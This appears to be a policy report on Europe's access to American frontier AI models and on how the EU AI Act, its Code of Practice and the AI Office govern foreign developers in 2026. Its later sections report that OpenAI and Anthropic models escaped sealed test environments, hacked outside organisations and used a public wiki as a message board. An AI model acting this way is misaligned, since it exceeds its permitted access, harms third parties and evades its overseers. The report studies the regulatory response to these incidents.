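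The June order worked much as the chokepoint effect describes. A handful of American companies serve most of the world's demand for closed frontier models, and the US needed to send only one letter to one of them. The order fits the theory less well on intent, because the theory is about coercion and the US demanded nothing from Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The evidence supports him, since the concessions came from Anthropic, which promised the government early access to new models, staff for joint research and computing power for its tests.

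Still, the order showed that the tool works, and the next government to use it may have other aims. Its main drawback as a sanction was that it also hit American customers, because Anthropic could not separate Germans from Americans at short notice. The 26 June exemption partly fixed this by replacing a test of nationality with a list of approved organisations. If developers also learn to verify where their users come from, cutting off Europe alone will become easier.

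Some of the conditions for a panopticon exist as well. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It has also promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports before publication. These are sensible precautions against hackers, and there is no public evidence that US agencies have used them to watch European customers. But ENISA had reason to negotiate its terms, because the precautions leave an American company holding a month of its European users' prompts and with closer ties to the US government than before.

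The theory also predicts that coercion drives customers away, and rival sellers seemed to agree. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Frontier models take much longer than a day to train, so the change in June was in the advertising. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, but contracts moving to those suppliers would be better evidence.

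### Would Washington do it again?

One reason to doubt that the EU could be cut off is that a long, general ban on sales to Europe would hurt American developers, their investors and the cloud providers that host the models. The developers have spent enormous sums on the assumption that the whole world will adopt their products quickly, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that treating new models as security threats could undermine that assumption. Anthropic objected to the controls within hours, sent senior technical staff to the Commerce Department on the next working day and had the controls lifted in eighteen days.

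The revenue argument is good for general sales but much weaker for the models that matter most for security, because those have few customers and earn little from any one continent. Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people could use, was back in Europe within three weeks, while ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5. The argument also doesn't rule out short interruptions, which can still do damage. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their daily work stopped mid-task, without warning or a contractual remedy. The hospital in Frankfurt might have noticed nothing in June, since it had no reason to trust patient records to a three-day-old model, but it would have noticed an order that covered all of Anthropic's models.

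The restored access could be lost again. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Congress and the administration are still considering export controls and licences to limit foreign use of advanced American models. Their main concern is China, but the June letter was also aimed at China and it cut off everyone.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare Europe's access to frontier models with its access to GPS. For years the US deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility alone persuaded Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of access are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models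 and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

I would put the private companies on the other side of the scale.

Frontier AI companies lobby to keep access open because their shareholders want foreign customers. The US military, which ran GPS, had no such commercial incentive. Galileo shows that Europe will pay to escape dependence on an ally, but a European frontier model would be a far larger and more continuous expense. A navigation satellite is useful for years, while a frontier model soon falls behind its rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the cost of the leading edge rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Even at the lower rate, a budget that pays for a frontier model this year would cover only half of one next year.

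### Europe's answer

The shutdown came days before G7 leaders met at Evian in France and the technology industry gathered at the VivaTech fair in Paris. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes technological sovereignty as the main concern at both. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires", but he proposed a smart strategy of cooperation.

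The Commission replied on 7 July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls Europe a "vulnerable user" of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". The plan's main proposal on access is a European Blueprint, due by the end of 2026, which would set out how developers can give European organisations safe access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The Blueprint would list criteria for agencies, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes.

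The Blueprint would also include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states, and ENISA is to help build a secure platform where operators can test models on simulated infrastructure. In the meantime, the Commission urges organisations to start using the AI already available to them, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws.

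These measures deal best with the problem of April, when Anthropic had to choose its partners and few European agencies were under consideration. A developer that wants to help European defenders would know whom to approach and what security to ask for, which might have shortened ENISA's three-month wait. The measures do much less about the problem of June, because the Blueprint is guidance that puts no new duties on developers, and even a binding European rule could not release an American company from an American order. Joint purchasing has the same limit, since a licence requirement would also stop a sale to 27 governments buying together.

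Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, see the contingency planning as an admission that Europe is already becoming a vassal. That is too harsh, because an organisation can plan for losing a supplier without being subservient to it, as hospitals do when they plan for power cuts. But hospitals have backup generators, whereas the Commission's plan for a European backup is to develop frontier models at home. It estimates that this would cost hundreds of billions of euros and concedes that public money could pay for only part of it.

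## What does EU law require of models built elsewhere?

The AI Act already sets binding rules for how foreign developers test, document and secure general-purpose models. It does not require them to sell to Europeans, so it gives the EU some influence over safety but does not guarantee access. The planned Blueprint on access is only guidance.

### How a foreign model comes under the Act

The duties fall on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The provider's location makes no difference, so an American company with no European office becomes a provider when it first sells access to a customer in the EU.

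The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways a model comes under the Act. A company can sell access over the internet or through a cloud service, put the model in a chatbot or phone app, install it on a customer's machines, or upload the weights to a public repository. Moonshot AI therefore comes under the Act by offering Kimi K3 for download in Europe, just as Anthropic does by selling access to Claude. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

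A model can also enter the EU market as part of another company's product. A software firm in Boston might buy access to an American model, build it into a program for hospitals and sell that program in Frankfurt. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and its developer to be the provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out any use of the model in the EU. The Boston firm then becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

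Customers who adapt a model rarely become providers. The Commission's rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own discharge letters would use a tiny fraction of that.

A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before entering the market. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

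### The compute threshold

A model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, mainly determines whether it counts as a GPAI model and whether it also counts as a systemic-risk model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess does not qualify, however large it is.

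The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. The Biden administration's Diffusion rule set its threshold for closed models ten times higher.

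The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for these. A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can try to show, for instance with benchmark results, that the model lacks these capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties rather than grounds for exemption.

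The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power matters more as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Companies usually know this in advance because they reserve chips long before a large training run, and the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of an American model months before its launch, at least if the developer plans to sell it in Europe.

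### What the law demands

Every GPAI provider has four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in their current wording. It must

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office to request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

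Open-source providers escape the first two if their model poses no systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", in the words of RGPD's *Article 55*. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission wants providers to address the risks of cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, people losing control of a model, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

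These duties require providers to follow a process. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Providers review their own models and can release them without a licence or the AI Office's approval. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* therefore overstates the law when it describes the EU as one of two governments "demanding pre-release review" from American developers.

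### The Code of Practice, before and after release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands Article 55 of the AI Act, which fits on a page, into ten commitments on safety and security.

A signatory must first write a framework for managing systemic risk and approve it at least two weeks before release. For each risk, the framework normally defines measurable tiers of capability, such as how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now. The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

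The company then identifies the model's risks, develops scenarios for how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

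The findings go into a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also covers the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the full one, by which time Europeans may have been using the model for three weeks.

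The Code requires signatories to supply the report without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to them. This exception matters for models built abroad. If American secrecy law prevents a developer from sharing the results of the US government's classified hacking test, the AI Office could receive a report with gaps on the same risk that worried the government.

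After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. It must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. It may not sue evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 working days. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The deadlines for reporting incidents run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

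| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the Frankfurt hospital's assistant left a drug allergy out of a discharge letter and the patient died, the developer in California would have ten days to report it. The ten days would start only once the developer knew, and a doctor might first have to trace the error to the model and tell the company. The Code requires signatories to make it easier for users to report such errors by telling them which channels are available.

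Some of the Code's security commitments lapse as open-weight models improve. A company does not have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

Signing gives a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. According to Samwald and colleagues, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

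### What the AI Office can do

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had five main powers:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, including access to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. It can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk.
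4. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can impose fines.

A company can face a fine just for refusing a request for information, giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. The AI Office therefore does not have to prove that a model is unsafe before penalising a company for obstruction.

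The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps the formal powers for cases where these talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

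The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph notes that other EU laws allow larger fines. The same provider could be fined up to €3 billion under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and up to €2 billion under data protection law.

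Withdrawal could cost the provider more than the fine. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, an order covering all its models would put €10 billion a year at risk. But the hospital in Frankfurt would also lose the model, much as European users lost Fable 5 in June. Using the Commission's greatest power over safety would therefore reduce access, which is a strong reason to keep it for extreme cases. The power is weaker against an open-weight model, because copies people have already downloaded stay in use.

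### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies whose systems were already on the market also got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. From the same date, the amendments ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

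The Omnibus did not delay the GPAI duties or the powers that came into force in August. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a grace period already in the original Act.

The Omnibus gave more time to the companies, many of them European, that build AI into medical devices or recruitment software, but not to the mostly foreign companies that develop the models. The rules for a triage system in Frankfurt do not apply until December 2027, but the developer of the American model inside it already has to assess and report risks.

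### Models that nobody outside the company has seen

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models before their release, and this is the largest gap in its coverage of foreign models. A developer can test a model and use it internally for months before any customer sees it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Researchers worry most about companies using such models to design their successors, because AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

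The argument that the AI Act does not cover models during testing starts with Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model reaches the market. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads these passages literally and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

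Other passages suggest that the Act's requirements also cover a model's development. Article 55 refers to risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, calls for measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The European Commission's guidelines say that this lifecycle starts with the main training run.

The two sets of passages are consistent if a company's obligations depend on whether its model is eventually released in Europe. According to Recital 97, the research exclusion does not release a company from its obligations once it places the model on the market. A company that plans a European launch has to assess risks during training because it will have to account for them later. If a company never launches the model in Europe, it does not become the model's provider under EU law, and the AI Office has little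 to enforce.

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected organisations. The definition of market placement includes free supply and sets no minimum number of customers, so the model would probably have counted as placed on the EU market if a single partner used it there. If no partner did, Anthropic owed the AI Office no risk assessment, even though it considered the model too dangerous to sell openly.

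Internal use is a harder case. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying them for its own use in the EU. For GPAI models, it mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, the article does not apply the model duties to a company that only uses its own model.

Pistillo argues that the model comes under the Act through the system around it. A model needs software, tools and permissions to do useful work, such as running experiments on the company's servers as a coding agent. These make it part of an AI system, which the company puts into service by giving it to its staff in the EU. Recital 97 then treats the model inside as if the company had placed it on the market.

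Recital 97 of the AI Act makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission concluded in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the exception does not cover these models. Its 2025 guidelines give a narrower example of internal use that counts as placing a model on the market, in which the process is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU.

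A company might still claim the exemption in Article 2(6), which covers models built and used only for scientific research. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would qualify, but one that helps to build a commercial chatbot probably would not.

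Pistillo's argument is plausible for a Californian company whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model. It is much weaker if only staff in San Francisco can use the model. A recital can guide how a court reads an article, but it cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The article on putting a system into service requires use "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so research results sent to Dublin might count. But that provision applies to systems, while the duties to evaluate a model and mitigate its risks are in Chapter V, which covers models. A company that wanted to stay outside the Act could keep both the model and its results away from its European staff.

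No EU court has ruled on the question. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, who edits the commentary, says that many of the law's most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

The Code partly fills the gap for companies that sign it. They promise to take account of the models they are developing or using when they write their frameworks, and to tell the AI Office how they have used a released model to develop or test others. The AI Office can therefore learn something about internal work from reports on public models, though probably only after the work has happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, more directly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. It therefore gives Europeans clearer protection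 than EU law does from a model that a Californian developer uses only internally.

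## Has EU regulation changed how foreign developers behave?

Most large foreign developers have promised to follow the EU's Code of Practice, and since August 2026 they have had to answer the AI Office's questions. It is much harder to attribute any particular safeguard to EU law, because many of the Code's requirements were based on what the leading companies already did, California passed a similar law within three months, and most of the documents that would show a change are confidential.

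### Why a company might follow EU rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and expanded the theory in a 2020 book. She wanted to explain why companies outside the EU follow rules that the EU writes only for its own market. Her theory has five conditions. The market must be too large to give up. The EU must have the staff and powers to enforce its rules, and it must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as the EU's 450 million consumers, rather than something that can, such as a bank's capital. Finally, making one product for the whole world must be cheaper than making a separate one for Europe, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

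Bradford uses "de facto Brussels effect" for companies choosing to apply EU rules worldwide, and "de jure Brussels effect" for other governments copying those rules into their own laws. A de facto effect can lead to a de jure one, because a company that already pays to comply with a rule may want its domestic rivals to have to comply too.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model to Europeans, so developers cannot avoid it by relocating. The EU's capacity to enforce the Act is weaker. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

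Whether one worldwide product is cheaper than a separate European version depends on the safeguard. A hypothetical American developer makes a profit of €20 billion a year, €4 billion of it in the EU. A testing rule requires it to test its model thoroughly and protect the weights, which costs €0.2 billion. Training and running a separate European model would cost another €0.6 billion, so one worldwide product is cheaper. A filter rule requires the model to refuse some requests that customers like, which cuts profit by 5% wherever the filter is on. Turning the filter on worldwide would cost €1 billion, while turning it on only for Europeans would cost €0.25 billion, including €0.05 billion of extra engineering.

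| Yearly cost to the developer | Testing rule | Filter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | €0.2 billion | €1 billion |
| Keep a separate EU version | €0.8 billion | €0.25 billion |
| Leave the EU | €4 billion | €4 billion |

The developer follows the testing rule everywhere and the filter rule only in Europe. It has no reason to leave Europe over either rule, but it might hold back a new feature that would earn €10 million there in its first few months and cost €30 million to clear with regulators.

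Some safeguards have to apply everywhere to work, while others can vary by country. Protecting only the European copies of a model's weights would be pointless, because a thief could copy the same weights from a server in Iowa. Developers can easily vary filters by country. In January 2026, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women, the social network X blocked some kinds of image editing for all users and others only where they were illegal. EU rules on training, testing and security therefore have the best chance of spreading beyond the EU. Reporting requirements are the least likely to spread, since a developer can report to the EU's AI Office without telling anyone else.

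### A prediction from 2022

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They tentatively concluded that parts of the coming law were likely to have both kinds of Brussels effect. They thought a de facto effect was most likely at large American technology companies whose products the law would class as high-risk.

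Nobody can yet check that last prediction, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now in force for general-purpose models were not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. (Anderljung now has a part in applying them, as one of the 60 experts on the European Commission's scientific panel.)

Some governments have written AI laws similar to the EU's, and others have not. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on "high-impact" uses and on models trained with a very large amount of computing. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk categories like the EU's in December 2024. Japan chose a law without penalties in 2025, and the US federal government has campaigned against the European approach. These cases fit the prediction of a partial effect, but "parts of the law" is an easy standard to meet, and the two countries where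 developers build frontier models have not copied the Act.

### Signatures and refusals

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral all signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers appeared on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025.

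A signature is weak evidence of changed conduct. Signing adds no legal duties and makes compliance easier to show, so a company that planned to change nothing might still sign. Refusals are more informative. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the copyright chapter, which suggests that the safety commitments were not very burdensome for it, or at least less burdensome than paying for training data.

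### Did the Code change safety frameworks?

Some companies had safety frameworks before the Code required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to write such frameworks. By March 2025, the American evaluation group METR had counted twelve published frameworks. The final Code appeared in July 2025, and its drafters could draw on these documents. Much of the similarity between the Code and company practice therefore comes from the drafters adopting what companies were already doing.

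Changes made after July 2025 are better evidence. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced Google, but Google said the addition built on its own research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, then signed the Code, which requires it to assess manipulation. If OpenAI now does so mainly in its confidential reports to the AI Office, the Code has changed its conduct in a way that outsiders cannot see.

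A Californian law makes it harder to tell which changes in developers' behaviour are due to EU regulation. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 and named SB 53 as the reason. Meta is a useful comparison because it is subject to SB 53 but did not sign the Code. If Google and OpenAI adopted a new safeguard and Meta did not, that would suggest the Code was the cause. If all three adopted it, the more likely cause would be SB 53, the AI Act itself or pressure from customers. Nobody seems to have made this comparison systematically.

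Another approach is to look for a practice so specific to the Code that a company would be unlikely to adopt it by chance. A good candidate is the division of responsibility for systemic risk described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories must divide this responsibility into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and explain the division in their frameworks, which an auditor could easily check. But the Commission published the study in October 2026, more than a year after the first signatures, because this part of the Code needed clarification. Companies may well have been interpreting it differently until then.

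The European Commission says the AI Office has held technical talks with providers since 2025 "to improve their practices" for assessing and reducing risk. These talks may have achieved more than published documents show, but the Commission has not said which practices improved.

### Products that Europeans got late

European regulation has had a more visible effect on release dates. The table shows some of the best-known cases.

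| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Withheld by the licence | Data protection and regulatory uncertainty |

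The AI Act's safety duties caused none of the first three delays, which ended before those duties applied. A company can also limit a delay to specific products. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from the start, because the competition rules that worried Apple covered its phones and tablets but not its computers.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 similarly withheld the vision models from companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. The hospital in Frankfurt could not have run the model itself, but it could have bought an American program that contained it.

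These cases support the feature-by-feature reasoning in the numerical example, because developers held back new products for months, and occasionally longer, but kept selling their main models. Companies also blame "European regulation" for delays that have different causes. Repealing the AI Act, for example, would not have brought Bard to the EU any sooner.

### The AI Office's first requests

In July 2026 two developers gave the AI Office an unusually clear reason to use its new powers. According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment and found previously unknown software flaws. The models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during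 tests. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

From 2 August, the AI Office could compel companies to answer its questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. He found that the supervisors had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

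Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions in an interview with Euractiv, which Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises. The office wanted to know

- how a company protects its models and buildings, including against theft by another AI system;
- what access outside evaluators get, and whether the company acts on their recommendations;
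- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Accounts differ on who received the EU's information requests. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Nemko Digital instead says that a few leading developers received safety questions, while more than 30 companies received separate copyright questions. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Reuters' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

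The August requests may not have been a response to the hacks, although Borak notes that they came afterwards. The questions closely match the Act's standing duties, and *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that, even before the powers took effect, the office was expected to begin with safety and security. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall", in German; Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks with the office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any.

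### From recall talk to a possible investigation

More incidents followed in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that requirement.

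On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software repository RubyGems. A journalist asked the Commission about the incidents the same day, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. However, Regnier was describing a legal power, and he did not name a model or set a deadline.

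Over the next month, the Commission moved from talk to formal questions. Its scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient and sent them formal requests. The panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed.

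OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says formal investigations could open in December or January. In early December, the Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, answered the EU AI Office's questions about failures inside their own test environments, including failures they may never have made public. This is the best evidence so far that the Act affects foreign developers' conduct, but the effect so far is on what they disclose. If they have also improved their containment, the Act may not be why, because the hacks and the threat of litigation gave them ample reason to do so. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a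 lawsuit connected with Hugging Face.

The EU cybersecurity agency gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups had called for the agency to get access, and in August the Commission had warned that it would ask developers for access where it had to. The Commission has left open whether the call or the warning helped, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

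A fine would take much longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August and gives a company access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings. There is a precedent for slow enforcement in the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms. The Commission opened its case against X under that act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

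### Does the Act apply to an escaped model?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office has a case. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and the Act exempts testing before release. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the office's authority.

Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex (2026) that the law cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent enters the real world. The text partly supports Uuk's view, because the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines that phrase as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face.

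Unnamed people familiar with the matter made a better argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents may count as a failure to assess risk. This argument works well for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began selling the GPT-5.6 family to the public in July, so it had to assess the risks of Sol's development too, and a containment failure is evidence of how well it did so. The argument is harder to apply to the unreleased model, which was not on the European market. The office could still ask why OpenAI had not foreseen, when assessing Sol, what Sol might do alongside a stronger model.

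Whether an incident affected the EU also matters, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market. The office can point to a victim in Austria, the Graz wiki, although using a wiki as a message board is much less serious than hacking a company.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed the EU's digital rules since it took office. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt the Code as drafted. That August, a joint statement on trade committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its laws were not negotiable. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named SAP and Mistral as possible targets. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the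 former commissioner behind the platform law, from entering the United States.

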